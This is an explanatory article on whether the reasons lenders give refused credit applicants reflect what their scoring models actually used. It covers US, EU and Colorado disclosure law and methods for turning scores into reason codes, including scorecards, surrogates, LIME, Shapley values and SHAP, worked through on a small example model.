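# Whether explanations given to affected people reflect the reasons a model actually used

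## What are people told when a model decides against them, and when is it true?

Many lenders use a statistical model to decide who gets credit. When a US lender turns someone down, the law generally requires it to send a letter, called an adverse action notice, that gives the main reasons or explains how to ask for them. The reasons are short, but the model may be very complicated. The applicant may spend months acting on those reasons, so it matters whether they reflect how the model made the decision. The same question comes up when a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, makes a decision and then explains it.

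A woman who is refused a credit card might get a letter based on *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the rules for these notices. She reads that a credit scoring system assigned numbers to the items in her application, that she did not earn enough points, and that she compared badly with other applicants on a few counts. The template lists four: "Insufficient bank references", "Type of occupation", "Insufficient credit experience" and "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report". (An inquiry is a lender's request to see her credit record, usually because she has applied for credit.) A real letter may list only two or three. Each is a reason code, a standard phrase that names one factor.

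### Scores, cutoffs and trees

A scoring model is a formula that turns what a lender knows about an applicant into a score, a number that estimates the risk of lending to her. The cutoff is the score at which the lender stops lending. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners, explains how developers build such a model. Its text dates from March 2007. Developers collect past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, plus about 750 rejected applicants, whose behavior they have to guess. They look for the items that best separate good accounts from bad ones, such as payment record, current debt or time with the same employer, and assign points to each possible answer. To score a new applicant, the bank looks up her answers in the resulting table and adds the points. A high total means low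 risk in some tables and high risk in others.

Anyone who holds such a table can read it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of utilization, the share of a person's card limits that they are using. A conventional table gives 85 percent utilization the same value for someone with a fifteen-year record and no missed payments as for someone with a two-year record and recent late payments.

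Many newer models consist of decision trees instead. One tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the file (is utilization above 60 percent? is the oldest account less than four years old?) and ends in a small number that depends on the whole path of answers. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the score is the sum of their numbers. Even if a lender printed out every tree, no single line would show how utilization affects the score, because utilization may appear in hundreds of places, behind different earlier questions each time. Sudjianto and Burakov constructed a simulated population to show how much its effect can depend on the rest of the file. Among people with long credit records, higher utilization always raises the risk. Among people with very new records and no account 60 days overdue, it lowers the risk until utilization reaches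 about 40 percent. Trees can learn both patterns, which a single fixed effect for utilization could not express.

*Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (FinRegLab, 2023) found that lenders who use machine learning often add a separate tool to explain the model's output. Explanations that such a tool computes from a finished model are called post-hoc explanations. Many of these tools assign each factor a share of the score, and the lender turns the largest shares into reason codes.

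Reason codes have two alternatives. The first is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have reversed the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives this example: "Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved". The second is a language model's own account. The model may answer in fluent prose when someone asks why it recommended a refusal, or it may write out its reasoning before giving the decision.

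### Four tests of a stated reason

If the letter names high card utilization as a reason, that statement could be true in one sense but not another, so it helps to check it in stages.

The reason given to an applicant should match her credit file, and the file should be correct. A letter can misdescribe her without anyone lying. The FDIC notes that some banks have not reported customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, which keep credit records, and that a scoring model might then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the missing limit. If her card has a $5,000 limit, she owes $1,800, and the most she ever owed was $2,000, her real utilization is 36 percent, but the model would use 90 percent. A letter citing high utilization would correctly report the model's input but describe her falsely.

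The reason in the letter must also be a factor the model used. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample notices with instructions, describes lenders who count references from banks but not from finance companies. If such a lender writes "insufficient credit references", the reason is wrong even if the applicant lacks references of every kind, because she could get a finance company reference and it wouldn't help her. The lender should write "insufficient bank references", and the agency does not let it simply tick the closest reason on the list.

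A stated reason can be true but too minor to explain the decision. If recent inquiries lowered an applicant's score by half a point and a bankruptcy lowered it by forty, "recent inquiries" is true of her file and the model did use it, but it is a poor explanation of why she got no card. Lenders can't solve this by listing everything. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A model with dozens of inputs will often lower a score for more than four reasons, so a person or procedure has to choose the main ones.

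A reason can pass all of these checks and still be of little use to the applicant. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual reason, even when the applicant cannot see what her car has to do with repaying a debt. Other reasons seem to offer practical advice but may not help. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who learns that her income is too low might find a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the model can then refuse her again. They also point out that advice is only one thing a person may want from a reason. She may want to know what the lender held against her, such as an old bankruptcy, whether or not she can change it.

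### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg's opinion paper on language-processing software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), separates two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning that led to the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

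An explanation for a credit refusal is faithful if the model used the stated factor and that factor contributed substantially to the decision, which are two of the checks above. A faithful explanation can still rely on an error in the file or be of little use to the applicant. "Age of automobile" can be faithful even though it sounds absurd, while "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested," which sounds sensible to nearly everyone, is unfaithful if the model has no income field.

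The second kind of failure is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an odd one would at least prompt the judge to ask questions.

An explanation can help people without reflecting how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a system highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task as a result, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached those answers. Asking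 readers whether they like an explanation, or measuring whether it improves their decisions, therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. The refused applicant is in a similar position, because she can compare her letter with her bank statements but not with the model.

Specialists also have trouble telling whether an explanation reflects a model's actual reasons. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. This seems a bigger obstacle for language models than for credit models, since a lender can rerun a set of decision trees with altered inputs as often as it likes. But reruns do not settle what an explanation claims. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria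 for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the demand for accuracy leaves this open. "Short credit history" could mean that the score would have been better without the short history, or that the short history was enough on its own to produce a bad score. One of these claims can be true of a refusal while the other is false.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. That seems the fair standard for a four-line letter, which has to leave out nearly everything about a model made of hundreds of decision trees. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favors explanations that sound right over faithful ones.

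### The model's reasons and the lender's

Lenders choose the cutoff score below which they refuse applicants. According to the FDIC, bank managers weigh the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses, and they often move the cutoff later to keep losses near a target. An applicant with the same file and the same score could therefore be approved for a card in March and refused in June because the bank had become less willing to take risks.

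Her letter would probably not mention that the lender had raised its minimum score. The longest checklist in the CFPB's sample notices offers 23 specific reasons and a blank line for others. All 23 concern the applicant, her application or her collateral, and none concerns the lender's cutoff. The closest the samples come is a sentence in the scoring letter about not earning enough points. A fuller answer would be "Your score was 610, and in May we raised the minimum to 620," which might be the most useful line in the letter for someone deciding whether to try another bank.

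Bank managers can also override the score. When they do, the FDIC observes, they bring in information that the scoring system does not consider, so an accurate account of the score may explain nothing about the decision. Some lenders refuse automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, regardless of the rest of the file. Others send scores near the cutoff to a person for review. Under the CFPB commentary, lenders should draw the reasons from the part of the process the applicant failed, or from both the score and the review if a reviewer turned her down after a near-cutoff score. The credit bureau supplies the file, including any errors, and often a score of its own, yet the sample letters state that it "played no part in our decision".

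### A small model to work with

Shanklin and colleagues set aside human intervention and consider refusals that come from a model and its cutoff alone. They describe an invented model that is small enough to work through by hand. In a lightly adapted form, it adds risk points for four facts about an applicant, and more points mean more risk:

| What the file shows | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Short credit history and high card utilization, both together | 4 |
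| A delinquency (a seriously late payment) | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 |

In the first row, a short history and high utilization together add 4 points, but neither adds any without the other. A points table with a separate row for each fact could not reproduce this, because it would need a value *a* for short history and a value *b* for high utilization such that *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *a* + *b* = 4. A single decision tree can reproduce it with two questions.

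The points are log-odds, so each added point multiplies the odds of default by the same factor. Three points multiply the odds by about 20, far more than in a realistic credit model, but the large numbers keep the arithmetic simple.

The applicant has all four facts in her file, and the file is correct. Her score is 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5. Shanklin and colleagues give no cutoff for this example, so assume the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. The lender refuses her, and its letter has room for two reasons. All four facts are true and the model used them all, so the lender can't choose which two to print by checking whether a fact is true and whether the model used it.

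## What does the law require the stated reasons to be?

The lender in the small example has four true facts about the applicant and room to print two. US law limits its choice through a statute, a regulation that implements it, and official comments on the regulation.

The duty to give reasons comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress first passed the act to stop widespread discrimination against women who sought credit, and later extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history. Its drafters thought a consumer would gain little from learning only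 that she did not meet a lender's standards, and more from learning that the problem was her short residence in the area, a new job, or too much existing debt.

The statute requires "specific" reasons, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B adds that the statement must indicate the principal reasons for the adverse action. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that a lender may not simply cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The sample letter's sentence about not earning enough points is therefore not enough on its own, and neither is a truthful statement that the lender had raised its minimum score.

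### What the official comments add

When a scoring system produces the refusal, comment 9(b)(2)-4 allows the lender to cite only factors that the system actually scored. The lender also may not omit any factor that was a principal reason, even if the other reasons it gives are true. But the comments do not define "principal", so when several factors weigh about equally, the lender has to decide which ones count as principal reasons.

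Comment 9(b)(2)-3 excuses the lender from describing how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the lender used an old-fashioned points table, the applicant can guess that her time at the address was too short. Decision trees make the guess harder, because the same factor can count against one applicant and in favor of another, as higher card utilization did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. A letter that gives "card utilization" as the reason would seem to comply, but a newcomer to credit could not tell from it whether to use her card less or more.

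The same comment probably allows the lender to leave out how factors combine. In the small model, a short credit history adds risk only when utilization is also high. If the lender prints only "length of credit history", it names a factor the model scored but doesn't explain how that factor affected the score.

Comment 9(b)(2)-5 gives two example methods for choosing the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example. Because the averages differ, the two example methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and a lender whose results match only one of them still complies.

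Both examples also assume that each factor has its own score, as it does in a points table. In the small model, short history and high utilization share four points, so the lender would have to divide those points between the two before comparing their scores with an average. The comments contain no rule for dividing them.

When a person decides without a score, the stated reasons must also relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

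### The key factors behind a credit score

The same letter may also list the "key factors" that lowered the applicant's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates credit bureaus and the people who use their reports, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose both the score and these factors. A footnote in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the statutory definition of key factors as all relevant elements or reasons that adversely affected the individual's score, listed in order of their effect on it. The list is generally limited to four factors, or five if the number of credit inquiries is one of them.

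Key factors explain a credit score, but ECOA requires the lender to explain why it refused the application. A bank might feed a bureau's score into its own model along with income and occupation. High card balances could have lowered the score, while the applicant's occupation led to the refusal. The letter would then have to state both facts, and the CFPB commentary states explicitly that listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA. Disclosing that the lender consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused an applicant because of delinquent debts on the report, it has to cite the delinquent debts as a reason.

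The FCRA requires the lender to rank the factors by their effect on the score, which is stricter than Regulation B, whose comments set no order. The FCRA also applies more widely, since employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report have notice duties too. But its definition of the factors does not specify how to measure a factor's "effect", which is most of the difficulty when a model's score depends on combinations of factors.

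### What the reasons are for

According to the CFPB's circular, the notices are meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, because lenders have to explain their refusals. They are also meant to show applicants how to improve their credit standing and to let them get mistakes corrected.

Each of these purposes requires a slightly different letter. To deter discrimination, the letter must give the real reasons, because a prejudiced lender could use invented ones to hide the discrimination. To expose an error, it must identify something in the file that the applicant can check, such as a late payment recorded by mistake. To educate her, it should also identify something she can change and the direction in which to change it. The reason "type of occupation" might lead an investigator to check whether the lender uses occupation to exclude women, but it offers little to an applicant who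 doesn't want to leave her job. Faithful reasons help with all these purposes, but education requires more, and the lender's freedom not to explain how a factor counted hinders education more than the others.

### The regulator changes its emphasis

The CFPB discussed complex models in a 2020 blog post, *Innovation spotlight*. The bureau hoped that machine learning would bring credit to some of the about 45 million Americans who had no credit record or one too thin for a widely used scoring model. It worried that uncertainty about the notice rules was holding lenders back, so it stressed that the rules are flexible. A lender need not describe how a factor affected its decision or choose its reasons from a fixed list. The bureau also invited lenders to test new kinds of notice under programs that offered some legal protection.

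In the post, the CFPB conceded that lenders might not know how to apply the example methods for choosing reasons, which dated from 1982, to current models. It wanted to learn how accurate explanation tools were, particularly on deep learning and on models that combine many parts. It also raised the problem of describing "interrelationships" between data sources in a reason that consumers could understand. The first row of the small model illustrates roughly the same problem.

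In 2020 the CFPB had treated hard-to-explain models as a reason to look for flexibility, but two years later its tone was much firmer. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported on Circular 2022-03, which the bureau issued on May 26, 2022. In the CFPB's view, a lender could not use a complex algorithm if doing so left it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau also added a notice to the top of its 2020 post, calling the post an incomplete description of the law.

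Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, addressed how specific a reason must be. Lenders had been asking whether they could rely on the checklist in the sample forms, and the CFPB replied that they could do so only if the listed reasons were the true ones. It gave two examples. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely not be good enough, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of what it implied about future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the lender would probably have to disclose details such as the type of establishment or the goods she bought. The circular cites a similar allegation from a 2008 complaint, in which the Federal Trade Commission said that a card company had lowered limits partly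 because customers used their cards at pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB argued that because creditors don't have to explain *how* a factor counted, it is more important that they name the factor precisely. An applicant can work out how "length of residence" counted against her, but she wouldn't know what to look at if the stated reason were "purchasing history."

The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The notice on the 2020 post still refers readers to Circular 2022-03.

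The withdrawal had a limited legal effect because Circular 2023-03 describes itself as a general statement of policy that imposes no legal requirements on anyone outside the bureau. The statute, Regulation B, the official comments and the instructions to the sample forms still bind lenders. Under those instructions, ticking the closest reason on the list is not enough. A lender that refuses someone because of her profession but cites her income still has to reconcile its letter with the comment that reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. There is no exception for complicated models. The shopping example is more doubtful, because the regulation does not spell out how much detail makes a reason "specific", and a lender could now defend "purchasing history" without facing a published CFPB position against it. Lenders also lost a signal about what the bureau would pursue,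 although state attorneys general and the bank regulators also enforce these laws.

### The 2026 rules

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, and it now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group. The change took effect on July 21. Under the old text, a lender that refused people in certain occupations, and so turned away more women than men, might have violated ECOA without intending to, unless it had a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less unequal way. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, as the accounting firm KPMG notes in *CFPB Final Rules* (2026), and this includes neutral-looking criteria that a lender designs or applies as stand-ins for a protected trait in order to disadvantage people.

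The rule left section 1002.9 unchanged, so lenders owe applicants the same reasons as before, but applicants can do less with those reasons under ECOA. An applicant whose letter named her occupation could once have used it to begin a disparate impact claim. On the bureau's present reading, she would need evidence of intent, which a reason code is unlikely to provide. Disparate impact claims are still available under the Fair Housing Act for home loans and under some state laws for other credit. The rule is also being challenged in court, so the bureau's reading may not last. NCLC describes a suit in the federal court in Washington that seeks to overturn the rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announces another, filed in Massachusetts on October 29, in which NCLC represents the plaintiffs.

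A separate rule of May 1, 2026 narrows the data that lenders must report about small business loans. CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists denial reasons among the items removed, so regulators and researchers will have one less way to compare the reasons that different lenders give.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also supervises national banks. On November 4, 2026, it issued a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026), a term the government now uses for artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers, but notes that the framework is better suited to generative and agentic systems, which write text or take actions on their own. For ordinary credit models, examiners use the principles in Bulletin 2026-13, which also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models (OCC, 2026).

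The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence gives little guidance on explaining a refusal. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the compliance section, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations, but its complexity and opacity may make it harder to "explain an outcome". The framework also lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when rating the risk of a particular use. It sets no enforceable standards, so it gives examiners no test of whether a stated reason is accurate.

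Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objected that the framework fails to address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group had also called for guaranteed explanations of all adverse credit decisions made with AI and independent audits of lending models. ECOA already nearly guarantees the explanations. The audits would add more, because auditors with access to the model could check the lender's explanation against it.

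### The European Union and Colorado

European rules govern the use of personal data generally rather than credit in particular. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, authorized by law, or based on her explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

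Article 22 does not mention an explanation. One of the GDPR's recitals does, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves. Article 15(1)(h) is a firmer basis. It requires a company, on request, to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences she can expect, at least when the company makes automated decisions about her that are covered by Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice has read "logic" to mean the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data.

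Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision with a system's help. It covers the high-risk systems listed in one of the Act's annexes, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Someone who believes a significant decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand an explanation from the organization that used the system. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

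Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment may have moved that date. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment delayed parts of Chapter III, which contains most of the duties for high-risk systems, and did not list Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A lender could argue that until those rules apply, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover.

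Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went further than the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). If an organization used such a system in an adverse decision about a loan, a job or housing, the law as passed required it to disclose the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and the types and sources of the data. In 2025, before any of the law took effect, the legislature postponed it to June 30, 2026. The law may have changed since, so the current text is worth checking before relying on it.

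### Factors, procedure or logic

The laws differ in what a lender has to explain, and also in whether the applicant has to ask.

| Law | What sets it off | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | The specific principal reasons, or notice of how to get them |
| FCRA | A lender uses a credit score in an adverse action | The score and its key factors, in order of effect |
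| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person asks about a fully automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person asks about a significant decision that used a high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | A high-risk system contributes to an adverse decision | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the data behind it |

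For the applicant in the small model, a letter listing "length of credit history" and "delinquency" would probably satisfy Regulation B. She would learn two of the factors but not how they worked. Information about the logic should also include the fact that her short history counted against her only because her card utilization was high. That might be the most useful thing for her to learn, because she can pay down a card much sooner than she can lengthen her history. An answer about procedure would be a third true account of the same refusal, and it could be quite different. She might be told that a model scored her, that the lender refuses everyone who scores above 6, and that nobody reviewed the result.

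The American duties depend heavily on the words "principal" and "key". A lender cannot apply either word without some way to measure how much each factor contributed to the score, and the legal texts leave that measurement largely to the lender.

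## How does a lender turn a model's score into reason codes?

A lender that uses a points table can compare the points an applicant earned for each factor with a benchmark, rank the shortfalls and print the standard phrases for the largest ones. Decision trees and neural networks have no separate points for each factor, so the lender first has to divide the score among the factors. There are several ways to do that, and they can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

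### Points lost on a scorecard

DMG's *PMML 4.3*, a technical standard for moving models between software systems, describes how to get reason codes from a scorecard, the table of points a lender uses to score applicants. Each factor has a baseline, which may be the maximum points available, the average that applicants earn, or some other value. If high scores are good, the software subtracts the applicant's points from the baseline. It adds up the differences for factors that share a reason code, then ranks the codes.

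Here is an invented applicant with a total of 97 points:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average applicant | Lost against maximum | Lost against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 75 | 62 | 35 | 22 |
| Card utilization | 15 | 55 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 50 | 28 | 30 | 8 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 30 | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| Time at address | 12 | 15 | 9 | 3 | −3 |

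A two-reason letter lists card utilization and payment record if the lender measures against the maximum, but payment record and recent inquiries if it measures against the average. The second letter omits utilization because the average applicant also falls 25 points short of the maximum for utilization. The negative number in the last row means she did better than average on that factor, so it can't help explain a refusal.

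FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which grew out of discussions with large banks, reports that some lenders prefer the maximum because they don't have to adjust it when they change the cutoff. But both example methods in the official comments use averages. A lender that uses the maximum has to rely on the permission for methods with substantially similar results, and in this table the maximum gives different results from the average of all applicants.

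Measuring against the maximum also means almost everyone falls short somewhere. According to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*, a consumer page from the company behind the widely used FICO scores, people with scores in the high 700s or 800s still receive reason codes, which generally show where they fell just short of full points.

The last step is to look up the phrase for each code. On several of the scores listed by FICO (2025), code 11 stands for "Amount owed on revolving accounts is too high" (revolving accounts are mostly credit cards). myFICO explains that a single missed payment may produce separate codes for how recent it was, how serious it was and how many accounts it affected. These could take up most of a four-line letter.

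### Surrogates and LIME

A neural network passes an applicant's data through several layers, each of which combines the previous layer's results into new weighted sums. By the last layer, the effect of utilization is mixed with the effects of the other inputs, much as it is in a large set of decision trees, so the lender has no separate points for each input to subtract from a baseline.

Some lenders restrict the model until they can read it directly. Others at first built a second, simpler model, called a surrogate or proxy, to predict the complicated model's output, and took their reasons from the simpler one. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) compared reasons taken directly from NeuroDecision, a commercial neural network, with reasons from a proxy that used logistic regression, the method behind many scorecards. The patterns differed,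 and the paper concluded that proxy explanations fail to comply with credit scoring rules. FinRegLab now advises lenders not to use proxies for adverse action notices.

The small model shows what can go wrong. It adds 4 risk points when an applicant has both a short history and high utilization, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for many recent inquiries. Suppose a lender fits a surrogate that scores each fact separately, and every combination of facts is equally common. The best-fitting surrogate starts everyone at −1 and adds 2 points for a short history, 2 for high utilization, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. It gives the applicant with all four facts 8.5 points, close to the model's 9.5.

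The surrogate does worse for people with a short history but low utilization. If the lender lowered its cutoff from 6 to 5, it would refuse someone with a short history, a delinquency and many inquiries, whose real score is 5.5. A letter listing three reasons from the surrogate would include that person's short history, even though the real model added nothing to the score for it.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) tries to reduce this problem by building a new surrogate for each applicant. It creates variations on the applicant's file, scores them with the production model (the one that makes the decisions), and gives more weight to the variations closest to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted results and uses that model to estimate each factor's importance. The simple model only has to be accurate for files similar to the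 applicant's.

Whoever runs LIME still has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose LIME tries all 16 combinations of the four facts in the small model, and multiplies a combination's weight by *k* for each fact that differs from the applicant's file. Short history and high utilization, the two facts that interact, then get 4/(1 + *k*) points each, while delinquency stays at 3 and inquiries at 2.5. Changing *k* from 1 to 0.25 raises the two interacting facts from 2 points each to 3.2, which moves them from last to first in the ranking. FinRegLab also notes that LIME's explanations are sensitive to this weighting, and that its use has declined as newer methods have appeared.

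### The Shapley value

Lenders increasingly use a method that runs the production model itself instead of a surrogate. It is based on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 proposal for dividing the gains from a joint project among its participants when each person's contribution depends on who else takes part. For a credit model, the participants are the factors, and the lender divides a difference in scores among them.

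Let *N* be the set of all *n* factors, and let *v*(*S*) be the score difference that a subset *S* of them produces. The Shapley value of factor *j* is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed expression is the amount that *j* adds when the factors in *S* are already present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those factors come before *j*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when *j* is added, across every possible order of adding the factors one at a time.

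*SHAP in Practice*, an online textbook chapter on credit models, lists four properties of this rule:

- The shares add up to the whole difference.
- Two factors that always add the same amount get equal shares.
- A factor that never changes anything gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of several smaller models, a factor's share is the sum of its shares in each. A lender can therefore work through a set of decision trees one tree at a time.

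Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties, but his proof leaves open how to calculate *v*(*S*). A credit model normally expects a value in every field, so someone has to decide what to put in the fields for the factors not in *S*. Different reasonable choices give different Shapley values for the same model and applicant.

### Baseline Shapley on the small model

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, fill those fields from a single approved profile, the reference. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure, as Shanklin and colleagues report. The method, Baseline Shapley, starts from the reference and switches its factors to the applicant's values one at a time. If *f* is the model's score, *x* the applicant and *r* the reference, then

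$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,r_{N\setminus S})-f(r)$$

The first term is the score of a hybrid file that takes its values for the factors in *S* from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME does not suit this comparison because a refused applicant and an approved one may be too far apart for any linear model to fit the region between them.

The reference is someone with none of the four problems, whose score is 0. The applicant's score is 9.5, so there are 9.5 points to divide among the problems. The delinquency adds 3 points and the inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the order in which the problems are added. A short history adds nothing if it comes before high utilization and 4 points if it comes after. Each case occurs in 12 of the 24 possible orders, so a short history gets the average, 2 points. The same reasoning gives high utilization 2 points.

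| Factor | Share of the 9.5 points |
|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 |
| High card utilization | 2 |

A two-reason notice therefore names the delinquency and the inquiries. It omits both the short history and the high utilization, although their combination accounts for 4 points, the largest single item in the model.

Nair and colleagues demonstrated the method on a neural network with ten inputs, which they trained and tested on 50,000 simulated card customers. One applicant had a predicted default probability of 29.4 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for the reference and a cutoff of 25 percent. The age of her oldest account made up 59.5 percent of the gap in log-odds between her and the reference, and inquiries in the past year made up 31.2 percent. The other eight inputs mattered little, so the explanation was simple despite the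 model's complexity.

The calculation requires one model run for every subset of factors. The small model takes 16 runs, and a model with 20 factors takes about a million, which Nair and colleagues still consider feasible. For models with more factors, they recommend combining related ones.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) applies the same averaging rule, but usually with many background records instead of one reference. It is also the name of a free software package. General-purpose versions estimate the values from a sample of subsets. A version for decision trees uses the structure of the trees to avoid most of the computation, and *SHAP in Practice* reports that this version takes milliseconds per applicant for a typical credit model.

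The software can fill in the missing fields in two ways, and the choice affects whether the reasons are faithful to the model. Suppose a model uses utilization and ignores inquiries, but people with many inquiries also tend to have high utilization. One version of SHAP fills in utilization from people who resemble the applicant in the fields already known. If she has many inquiries, her expected utilization rises, and so does her expected risk, so SHAP attributes part of the score to inquiries even though the model ignores them. The "interventional" version fills in utilization without regard to her inquiries and attributes nothing to them. *SHAP in Practice* prefers this version for reason codes, which seems right because lenders may cite only factors that the system actually scored.

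FinRegLab finds that lenders tend to use a related method, Integrated Gradients, for neural networks. It changes all the inputs gradually and together, in a straight line from the reference's values to the applicant's, and adds up how much of the change in the score is due to each input. Because it relies on the score changing smoothly, it does not directly suit decision trees, whose scores jump.

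All these methods run the model on files that may not belong to any real person. If the software combines an applicant's utilization with someone else's balance and credit limit, the three numbers may be inconsistent, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always switching all three together.

### Choosing the reference and the scale

Nair and colleagues describe several reference profiles a lender could use. One has nearly the best value on every factor, and another is more typical, such as the median. A third is the profile closest to the applicant's that the model would approve, and the lender could limit that search to profiles that differ only in things the applicant can change. Sudjianto and Burakov instead average over a sample of applicants who narrowly passed, using 50 for each refusal in their simulation.

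By default, many versions of SHAP compare the applicant with a random sample of the development data. The result explains how the applicant differs from a typical person in the data, who may or may not have been approved. FinRegLab reports that many lenders instead compare the applicant with approved applicants, while others use everyone who applied. Changing the comparison group can change the leading reason even when the model and the applicant's file stay the same.

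The lender also has to decide whether to divide up a difference in log-odds or in default probability. Nair and colleagues use log-odds because developers usually fit credit models on that scale, but their method works on either. The choice can change what the letter says. Suppose zero risk points in the small model means log-odds of −6, or a default probability of about 0.25 percent. The cutoff of 6 points then corresponds to a probability of 50 percent, and the applicant's 9.5 points to 97 percent.

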